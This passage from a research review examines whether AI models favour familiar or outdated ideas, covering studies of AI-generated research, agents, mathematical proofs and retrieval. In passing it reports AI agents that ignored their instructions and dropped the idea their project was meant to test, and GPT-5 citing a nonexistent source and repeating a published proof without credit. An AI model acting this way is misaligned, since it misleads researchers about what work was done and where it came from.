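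The range of AI models shrank most strikingly, from an effective number of 1,232 in the papers to between 59 and 96 in the suggestions, depending on the assistant. An effective number is the number of equally common options that would be as varied as the real, uneven mix. Ten models used equally often have an effective number of ten, but if one accounts for 91% of uses and the other nine for 1% each, the effective number is between one and two under either of the usual formulas. Rarely used options add little to the effective number, so the assistants may have named many more than 96 models in total.

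The assistants differed from the papers mainly in whose models they suggested. That difference was three to five times as large as the difference in any other feature, such as the type of dataset. Compared with the papers, the suggestions underrepresented models from universities and other small developers that appeared only once, by 23 to 24 percentage points. Some of these may be models that a paper's own authors built, which nobody could name from the research question alone. Academic models that had been reused were slightly overrepresented, by 4 to 6 points, so the assistants weren't simply favoring large companies.

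The study also compares many research teams' choices with a single assistant's. One researcher answering all 1,000 questions would probably draw on a shorter list than the teams did. But if all the teams asked the same assistant, their choices would come from its shorter list. Asking different assistants would add only a little variety, because the assistants' rankings of the options correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.68, and with the papers' rankings at 0.33 to 0.56.

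Carlon and colleagues checked whether the assistants were just reciting popular options and found that the suggestions fit the individual questions. They did not measure how good the suggestions were. The results also don't show that the suggested models were old. Recent papers may use models released after the assistants' training data ended, which could explain part of the difference.

### One research design in economics

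AI-written economics papers rely heavily on difference-in-differences, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change in places that adopted it with the change in places that did not. If employment grows by 5% in a region with a new policy and by 3% in a similar region without it, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 papers by AI systems in the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project with 41 human papers from two leading economics journals. Difference-in-differences was the main method in 74% of the AI papers and 24% of the human ones.

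Difference-in-differences is popular but not outdated. Economists published important refinements of it in 2020 and 2021, and leading journals still publish papers that use it. The result is therefore evidence that models concentrate on a common method, but it doesn't show whether they favor outdated ones.

The project's design also explains much of the concentration. Its software searches for policy changes and natural experiments, where similar groups happen to be treated differently. Difference-in-differences suits such situations, and an economist with the same instructions would use it often too. Li did not test what the models would choose without those instructions.

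Li also concludes that weak ideas account for about 71% of the quality gap between the AI and human papers, and weak execution for the rest. To rate the ideas, Li used two language models trained on thousands of past publication decisions. On average, the models gave the human papers a 47.1% probability of having an exceptional idea, compared with 16.5% for the AI papers. But the models had learned to associate exceptional ideas with top journals, which is where the human papers were published. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how closely an idea resembles what those journals publish.

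### Ideas that connect existing work

Models tend to develop the literature differently from researchers, even when both start from the same papers. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They showed nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new research idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas by motivation and method.

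A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. A model with this tendency would mostly rearrange known methods, although a good combination can be an advance.

The models' prompt may have encouraged them to combine ideas from different papers, because it told them to find gaps across the papers they received. The human ideas came from finished papers, and the prompt used to summarize them asked how each departed from earlier work. Researchers given the models' prompt might also have proposed more combinations.

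Most of the combinations weren't superficial, according to the model that sorted them. It classified 20.6% of ideas from Qwen3-8B, a small model, as superficial combinations, but only 0.1% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's ideas also scored slightly higher than the human ideas for identifying a precise obstacle. So each idea can be reasonable even when the whole set is narrow.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied agents instructed to be original. They used five language models and five methods to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. The methods ranged from a single prompt to a tournament between competing ideas. Each attempt started from five papers published between 2020 and 2025. In one method, they prompted the agents for ideas that were "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

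Tang and Yang compared the ideas by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. Within a research area, the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. Their average distance from the five starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This comparison may overstate how far human researchers move from earlier work, because a paper can cite another in passing while studying something quite different. The starting papers were also recent, so staying close to them doesn't show a preference for old ideas.

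For a third measure, more closely related to age, Tang and Yang listed the keywords that appeared most often in each field's papers the following year. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, compared with 36.5% for human papers that cited the starting papers. The agents may have lagged behind their fields, or their ideas may have been repetitive. Tang and Yang pooled the keywords from all the ideas in an area, so a repetitive set would cover fewer of the field's keywords even if each idea were up to date. Four of the five language models were also fairly small, although the ideas from the fifth, GPT-5.4, were the least spread out.

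### When the work gets difficult

An agent can begin with a new idea and abandon it when the work gets difficult. This happened in some of the four projects run by Trehan and Chopra, who supplied the Hanabi example at the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas and wrote the plans, and Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, carried them out. Three projects failed, and the fourth led to a paper accepted by a conference for research with AI authors.

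The coding agent repeatedly chose common defaults over its instructions. It used an outdated command for Modal, a cloud computing service, although it had the current documentation. It expected HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI safety, to use the standard column names "Prompt" and "Response". It also rewrote a TensorFlow program in PyTorch, so in that case its familiar choice was the newer and now more popular library.

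The agent also dropped the idea that one project was supposed to test, which was to combine a recent world model (a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions) with a particular planning method. When it ran into time limits with only 1% of the training steps complete, it said it would switch to a simpler actor-critic approach, which it called "aligned with cutting edge ML research". Actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value, are decades old.

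Time pressure could explain that choice without any preference for common methods, since the agent treated slow training as an error and looked for something quicker. Simple methods are often common too, so a few cases can't separate the two explanations. Trehan and Chopra tried leaving library and dataset names out of the early plans and supplying documentation just before coding, but the agent still often went back to old library versions after an error.

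*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents that had far more resources. An agent was given the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and an author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. One question was about controlling the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for tables normally handles. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and powerful processors for experiments.

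The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues describe five recurring failures, but these don't include the preference for familiar or outdated libraries that Trehan and Chopra found. The agents completed all the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that the researchers fixed. They ignored instructions about matters such as how long to explore and how many pages to write. The original authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so the agents didn't start from an obviously outdated view of the problem.

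Like the earlier agents, these retreated from ambitious plans. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Both relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial data and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewer of the second paper found no original positive contribution in it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, and this agent had most of the same failures, although it found and used real data.

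This is weak evidence that the library problem has gone away, because it covers only two questions. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code but did not count outdated libraries, and they might not have noticed an old library that worked. The result does fit the finding that current coding agents usually install the latest release where a command fetches it for them. It also suggests that researchers studying stronger agents should look for conservative choices in the experiments as well as in the software.

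### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

IdeaTaste, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, is the largest comparison of models' research proposals with a field's later work. It covers machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using literature that ended in 2025, and the researchers compared these with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. The agents worked from only a description of the field, an assigned topic, statistics on what the field studies, or an assigned topic plus other agents' earlier proposals.

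One score measures how closely the proposals' references match those of the human papers, and the other how closely the ideas match. A language model summarizes each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model then compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and records which parts match.

Rarer matches get more weight. If a fraction p of human papers share a given part with another human paper, a match on that part has a weight of −log₂ p. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of human papers shared a problem with another paper and 4.0% shared an approach, so a matching problem has a weight of about 1.8 and a matching approach has a weight of about 4.6.

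The human level is the score that human papers get when compared with one another. On average, the AI proposals reached 26% of that level on references and 18% on ideas, and no set of proposals reached half of it on either. The human level for ideas is only about 12%, because most papers in a field differ from one another, so the AI proposals scored about 2% on ideas.

That gap is partly due to sample size. Each human paper could match any of more than a thousand others, while most sets of AI proposals contained only 300. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having two models write as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times more. The models' scores rose slowly and leveled off well below the human level.

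The models matched researchers more closely on what to study than on how to study it. For machine learning systems, the table shows the share of human papers that had a match on each part of the idea, with ranges across the four kinds of guidance.

| Part of the idea | Match in other human papers | Match in Llama 4 Scout's proposals | Match in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 7.1–12.1% | 1.0–1.8% |
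| Motivation | 42.6% | 17.6–23.5% | 1.1–3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.8–1.3% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9–2.4% | about 0.1% or less |

In one example, two proposals by Qwen3.8-27B address the same problem as a human paper. Some language models are divided into parts called experts, only a few of which run for each token. A device with little memory must keep the other experts in slow storage and fetch them when needed. The human paper retrained the component that selects experts so that it would choose recently used experts again. One proposal leaves the network unchanged and uses the prompt's topic to predict which experts to load in advance. The other retrains the selecting component, as the human paper did. The first proposal's approach doesn't match the human paper's, but it is not obviously older.

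### Low agreement is not a preference for old ideas

A proposal that matches no 2026 paper may be outdated, but it may also be original, unworkable or just different. Determining whether the proposals were old requires comparing them with older papers.

Zhong and colleagues applied the same scoring method to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals in automated research and to human papers from 2026, but searched for matches among papers published through 2025. The human papers scored 10.3%, and the model's proposals scored 4.2% to 6.3%. The relative difference was larger for approaches alone, where 3.4% of the human papers matched earlier work, compared with at most 0.5% of the proposals.

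This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a model just repeats published ideas. But it covers only one model and one field, and the human papers include follow-ups by the same research groups, which tend to resemble earlier work. A new proposal can also be a combination of old techniques. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models often propose such combinations, but neither study measured how old the techniques were.

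The evidence for convergence is clearer. Given only a description of the field, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1,136 proposals that covered 36 kinds of task, while the same number of human papers covered 200. The ten most common kinds made up 94% of the task labels on the proposals and 44% of those on the papers. When agents were given topics and could read earlier proposals, they covered 192 kinds of task, but their proposals matched only slightly more human ideas.

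### Why older models matched more

Two of the six models could not have seen any 2026 papers in training. Llama 4 Scout's training data end in August 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5's public internet data end in February 2025. Yet these two averaged 3.10% on idea matching, about 26% of the human level, while the four models released in 2026 averaged 1.68%, about 14% of the human level.

If a lack of recent knowledge were the main obstacle, the newer models should have done better. Some of them may have seen part of the 2026 literature. Zhong and colleagues tested whether such exposure helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data end in March 2026. Relative to the human level, it matched papers from January to March better than later ones in 9 of 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

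This does not show that older models have better research taste, meaning better judgment about which problems and approaches to pursue. Most of their lead comes from Llama 4 Scout, since Haiku 4.5 scored about the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Llama's matches were mostly on problems and motivations. It may have scored well by stating problems broadly, which makes them easier to match, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this. All six models could also search the literature through 2025, so the older ones could fill much of their knowledge gap.

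### What reviewers thought of the proposals

Zhong and colleagues also had eleven reviewers judge the quality of 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which. Each document received two reviews, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was smallest for presentation, at 4 points, and largest for expected success, at 20.

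Half of the proposals had a matching human paper. Matched and unmatched proposals both scored about 11 points below the papers overall. On expected success, the matched proposals scored 15 points below the papers and the unmatched ones 26 points below. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions, not good ones that researchers had overlooked.

That may be right on average, but the comparison favors the human papers. Their authors had already done the work, and projects that fail often never become papers, whereas nobody had tried the proposals to weed out the ones that fail. The reviewers also guessed that AI had written 86% of the proposals, compared with 39% of the papers. If they disliked writing that looked AI-generated, their guesses could have affected the scores.

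Agreement with researchers was also a poor predictor of quality across models. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet its proposals scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. The review did not score whether ideas were outdated, so it can't show whether old ideas caused the low ratings.

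### AI use across the sciences

If many researchers rely on models with similar habits, published science could cover a narrower range of topics. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such a change in 41.3 million papers. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. The researchers used a language model to identify papers whose research had used AI.

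According to a University of Chicago summary, AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Individual scientists seemed to benefit, since those who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

Hao and colleagues find that research using AI moves toward the areas with the most data. Their study covers many kinds of AI, including tools that existed decades before chatbots could suggest a research topic. The shift could happen because the tools need data to work, regardless of which ideas are common in a language model's training text.

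Other AI tools can draw scientists toward neglected subjects. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold gave scientists information about proteins they had neglected, whereas language models tend to know least about subjects few people have written about.

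The *Nature* study is also observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists who adopt AI may already work on popular topics with plenty of data, and those topics might have attracted more researchers anyway.

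## Do models depend on familiar methods in mathematics?

In 2025, researchers found that models were too confident in familiar mathematical methods, but since autumn 2026 models have also produced methods that experts consider new. Other recent results apply known techniques in unexpected places, as mathematicians' results often do. Computers can check mathematical proofs, unlike the results of most research, so a model that tries a familiar method first loses only computing time if the method fails.

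### Overconfidence in known methods

The main evidence that models depend on familiar methods comes from Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, mathematicians who used GPT-5 on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Their account appears in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere.

One problem asks how large a set of whole numbers, up to some limit, can be if multiplying any two members (or one by itself) and adding one always gives a multiple of a prime squared. The numbers 7, 32, 57, continuing in steps of 25, have this property; 7 × 32 + 1, for instance, is 225, or 9 × 25. Erdős asked whether any set could be larger. GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, suggested the key idea, that a single number from outside the pattern would severely restrict all the others. The model made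 many errors in working this out, and Sawhney turned the idea into a proof that also drew on online comments by three other people.

Sawhney and Sellke concluded that models propose plausible strategies but often miss simple examples that rule them out, and are "overly confident in the power of existing methods". They don't find this surprising, because mathematicians, like other researchers, seldom publish their failures. The literature rarely explains why an obvious strategy doesn't work or why a technique can't solve a whole class of problems.

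A chessboard puzzle illustrates the value of such explanations. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed, 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can't cover the remaining 62 squares. An argument that only counts squares can't prove this, because removing two corners from the same side also leaves 62 squares, and dominoes can cover those, with three in the shortened row and four in each of the other seven. A proof must therefore use some difference between the two boards, such as color. Diagonally opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves unequal numbers of the two colors, but every domino covers one square of each. The finished proof shows that coloring works, but a reader also needs to know about the second board to see why counting squares doesn't.

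If this explanation is right, the model overestimates familiar methods because it lacks information about their failures, not because it favors methods that appear often. Trehan and Chopra treat the overconfidence as another form of the bias that made their coding agent reinstall old libraries, but the two could need different remedies. Sawhney and Sellke based their impression on a few problems. They did not count how often the models were overconfident or compare them with mathematicians, who also pursue hopeless strategies.

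Another case in the collection shows the same overconfidence. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain error-correcting code needs if it is built from a network of n points. A standard argument, which chooses the code at random, shows that about n checks are enough. GPT-5 found this argument immediately, then gave a series of faulty proofs that the number could not be much smaller. One relied on an online answer that did not exist. The correct number is n/2, rounded down. The researchers admit that the standard answer is tempting and that they had not thought much about the question before asking it.

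Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI, tested GPT-5 Pro on a recent theorem about gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The theorem gives step sizes for which no step brings a bigger improvement than the one before. In suitable units, the paper's first version guaranteed this for steps up to 1 and showed that it can fail above 1.75. Given that version, GPT-5 Pro extended the guarantee to 1.5, using what Bubeck calls a more canonical variant of the original proof. A later version of the paper had already reached 1.75 by combining inequalities more cleverly. OpenAI's internal models, which could work for hours, also reached 1.75 without seeing the paper. In this case, a different model with more time got past the limit of the standard approach.

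In November 2025, Timothy Gowers, another contributor, wrote that models were not yet likely to find the main idea for a difficult problem, by which he meant one that a field's "standard bag of tricks" could not solve.

### New constructions and borrowed tricks

A year later, AI had solved many such problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Many mathematicians had tried the usual methods on these problems, so a model that only repeated those methods would probably not have solved them.

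A model can solve an old problem without a new idea by searching for a counterexample, a single case that breaks a general claim, but counterexamples account for only a minority of the results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 open problems on which OpenAI released papers on October 6. These shares don't measure originality, since a general proof can use old methods and a counterexample can require a new construction.

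Experts have to read the proofs to judge their originality. The most closely studied is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. It is that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method exists unless one exists for a huge class of other hard problems.

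Proofs of this kind write a possible solution in a redundant form, called a code, so that a few random checks can show whether it is valid. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the proof on the night of its release. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted her messages about it in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from both the long code and the short code, which are familiar in the field.

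Moshkovitz then studied the proof for several weeks with Khot and other specialists. In the abstract of a November lecture, reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she still called the code the proof's innovation, but described it as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is standard, and earlier attempts to prove the conjecture with it had stalled. So the construction is new but, like most new constructions, recognizably builds on an older one.

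Mathematicians were also inventing codes for this purpose. A few months before OpenAI's release, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, with a new code of their own, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI's model went further in the same direction, rather than relying on the codes most common in the literature.

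Other solutions reuse a known technique. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite technique of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found this technique, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as possible. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says that mathematicians themselves mostly reapply a few tricks with skill. By that standard, reusing known methods is normal, and the skill is in seeing where they apply. The technique is also specialized, so its reuse is not evidence that the model favored the most common methods.

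Two more results from the October release are hard to explain by a preference for common ideas. One speeds up matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers. The number of steps for n-by-n grids grows roughly as a power of n, and the new method lowers the exponent from 2.373 to 2.25. Aaronson says it uses a completely different approach from earlier methods. The other result answers a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007. Most specialists expected the opposite answer, so a model that followed their opinion would have tried to prove the wrong statement.

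When people reuse a method, that is another sign that it contributes something new. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. One week later, researchers adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

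These cases aren't a random sample. In the days after the October release, Aaronson wrote that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs, and experts have since publicly discussed the ideas in only a few of them. Surprising proofs probably attract more comment than routine ones, so the 372 papers as a whole may be more conventional than the famous examples.

### When the old technique still works

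The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a clear recent case of AI relying on an old technique. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions it has in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one with rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29 in 2024. Since August 2026, searches that mostly use AI have raised it to 32.

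Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that all the new curves come from the technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which obtains curves by slicing a particular surface. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimates that the searchers have tried about 10 billion billion curves. Only three of them are known to have rank 32 or more.

This looks like dependence on a familiar method, but it may also be a sound choice. The technique held the record before searchers began using AI, and Elkies helped find one of the new curves with it. For a long time, his surface was the only one known to work well. Since August, Li has found several others. The searchers also wanted higher ranks, which they could get by using a proven tool on more curves.

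More searching is unlikely to settle whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks that will take a new idea. His collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one. In this area, both AI and human researchers have extended an old method a long way without replacing it.

### What a proof checker changes

Many of the recent proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Such checking makes a preference for familiar methods much less harmful.

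Suppose a model tries a familiar method in 90% of its attempts at a problem and a new method in the other 10%. Only the new method can solve the problem, and it succeeds one time in twenty. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success overall, so the model needs 200 attempts on average, compared with 20 if it always used the new method. The preference makes the proof take ten times as many attempts but doesn't prevent it, since the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is above 99%.

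Those 1,000 attempts would include about five correct proofs and 995 failures, many of them plausible. A checker lets the model or its user discard the failures automatically. Without one, someone would have to read every attempt or trust the first convincing one, which would probably use the familiar method.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the model sometimes tries the new method. Convergence weakens the first assumption, since runs with the same blind spot will fail on the same problems. If the model never tries the new method, more attempts won't help.

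A checker can also help within a single attempt by identifying the step where the model's argument fails, so that the model can try another approach. These failures provide some of the information that Sawhney and Sellke found missing from the literature, at least for that problem. A checker would also have rejected GPT-5's faulty proofs about the error-correcting code.

Proof checkers also don't favor familiar-looking arguments, as a human rater might. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper too badly written to read without AI help, and a tired referee might have rejected it. The Lean version established that the proof was correct before anyone understood its central idea. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million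 lines of Lean, which is more than anyone could check by hand.

The models became more capable this year, and no one has published a comparison of the same model with and without a checker on these problems, so it is unknown how much of this year's originality is due to checking. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of OpenAI's October results had a complete Lean proof. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If that includes failed attempts, most results did not require thousands of tries, so the models must often have chosen a workable method fairly early.

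Failures would be more informative. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. If it had repeatedly tried standard methods on the rest, that would be strong evidence that it depends on them. But OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems, all among its successes. Earlier models failed even more often. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems with a success rate of 1% to 2%. It also reports Terence Tao's warning that people rarely publish failures.

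A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but can't tell whether its method is the best one. Moshkovitz suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture may have another proof, based on a more natural code. Likewise, a model could pass the check with a long argument that uses old methods when a recent theorem would give a short one. Outside mathematics, including in most alignment research, there is usually no way to check even validity like this.

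### Famous problems and neglected ones

A preference for popular ideas can also affect which problems a model works on, even when its methods are new. The recent results are heavily concentrated on well-known problems. The October release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to an AI-made ranking that Leech and colleagues cite.

Different companies also choose the same targets. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture is that computing the permanent, a quantity defined for a grid of numbers, requires far more additions and multiplications than computing a similar quantity called the determinant. The two proofs establish different lower limits on the work required, and Anthropic's is stronger, so they are not simply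 copies of each other.

People probably chose most of these problems. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the usual procedure as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician has publicized, giving a model the link and waiting an hour or two. He calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". OpenAI has not explained how it selected its problems, as Henry Wilton complains in the reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts. The concentration on famous problems is therefore weak evidence about which problems models would choose on their own.

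Famous problems are a good test of method because many experts have already failed to solve them, but they are a poor test of research taste because someone has already decided they are worth solving. Djbinder's ranking by mentions has the same limitation, and it can't show whether valuable but little-discussed questions are being neglected.

Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, points out that his colleagues also work out what the good conjectures should be. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to take charge of deciding which mathematics is worth doing. None of the autumn results tests whether a model could do this well, because each started from an existing question.

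### Finding solutions that people had forgotten

A model can be good at finding old work without preferring it, and mathematicians have benefited from that skill. At the end of October 2025, Thomas Bloom's online list of Erdős problems marked 685 of 1,105 as open. That label meant only that nobody working on the list had found a published solution. Sawhney and Sellke had GPT-5 search the internet for a solution to every open problem. It found existing solutions to ten of them and substantial partial results on ten others.

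Some of these solutions were very hard to find with ordinary searches. One was a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. GPT-5 found another by matching its mathematical content, because the solution followed from a more general theorem in a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem.

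This is almost the opposite of favoring frequently discussed work, because the papers were old but obscure. A model relying on stored knowledge would probably have done worse, since models recall rarely mentioned work poorly. The search also had a precise target, and Sawhney and Sellke could check each reference by reading it. Someone looking for the best method for a vaguely defined research problem has neither advantage.

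Recovered solutions are easy to mistake for new ones. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how OpenAI researchers drew a public rebuke in October 2025 for celebrating these finds as if GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. A model can also repeat a published proof without naming its source. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged GPT-5's faulty arguments about their code, it gave a correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof almost three years earlier. When asked again in a new conversation, GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper.

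Solving an open problem doesn't always show that a model is original, because a solution may already exist that nobody has connected to the problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, assumes that a model can't copy an answer because nobody has published a full one. That assumption is safe for the Riemann hypothesis but less so for an obscure Erdős problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* notes that many AI solutions to Erdős problems proved less original than they first appeared.

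Bloom, Tao and others have since begun posting unsuccessful searches on the list's website. When several models can't find a solution to a problem, mathematicians have some reason to think it really is open. The posts are also a small public record of failure, which mathematicians have rarely kept for their proof strategies.

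## Do search, dates and better training remove the preference?

Each remedy helps with part of the problem, but none removes the preference. Adding a date to the question can bring out newer knowledge that a model already has, and search can supply knowledge it lacks. But search agents often base their queries on the model's existing guesses, and models that rank search results can give too much weight to recent dates. Asking for several ideas makes the answers more varied, though not necessarily newer. Training on citations or journal decisions brings a model's judgment closer to its field's, including the field's preference for popular topics.

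### When a document contradicts the model

Retrieval helps only if the model uses what it reads. Researchers test this by giving a model a statement that conflicts with its stored knowledge, then asking about it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked them for the capital of Poland. They tested 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on six kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a book's author.

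On average, the models gave the remembered answer 24% of the time. Larger models did so more often, partly because small ones had no answer to remember for many of the questions. 17 of the 31 models also gave the remembered answer more often for countries that people write about a lot, as expected if models prefer frequently discussed information. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not show this effect.

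All 31 models gave the supplied answer a higher probability when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the bare statement, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. The wording of the question could matter even more, since a change of wording in Qwen3-14B moved the share of remembered answers by 95 points.

Such differences help explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two of them. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models answered from memory 47% of the time. In the other, models followed a fluent false passage 96% of the time. In a third study, which supplied 50 to 100 passages, models answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

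Most of these tests used false statements, so a model that ignored them was factually correct, and models may resist a real paper less. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text persuades models least about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. The best method for a task can change over time and be disputed, so models may still resist a real paper about a better one.

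### Search agents start from their own guesses

A search agent chooses what to read, so its stored knowledge can affect the result before it opens any documents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this with BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With no tools and four attempts per question, six models answered 26.1% of the questions on average, and the best, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5%. The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported a correct answer. The average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score to 8.0%.

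The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But the result is also evidence against this, because an agent that trusted its memory would still have scored 26%. These agents gave up correct answers when search failed to support them, and some of the remaining documents only looked relevant. Stored knowledge therefore seems to influence where agents look more than which answers they accept.

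The search logs support this reading. For every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three steps only 25% to 32% of the time. People also start from guesses, which is not a fault in itself, and the study did not trace where human searchers got their queries.

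The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, all 11 models scored below 2%. With search, they scored 28.0% to 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the new set was no harder for them.

Eight of the 11 agents still did better than the people. The agents lost most of their lead when they couldn't rely on memory, but they could search about as well as a person, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to find recent work. However, requests for a good method usually lack the clues that rule out wrong answers in the benchmark's questions, so an agent that finds support for its first idea has no reason to keep searching.

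### The first query limits the result

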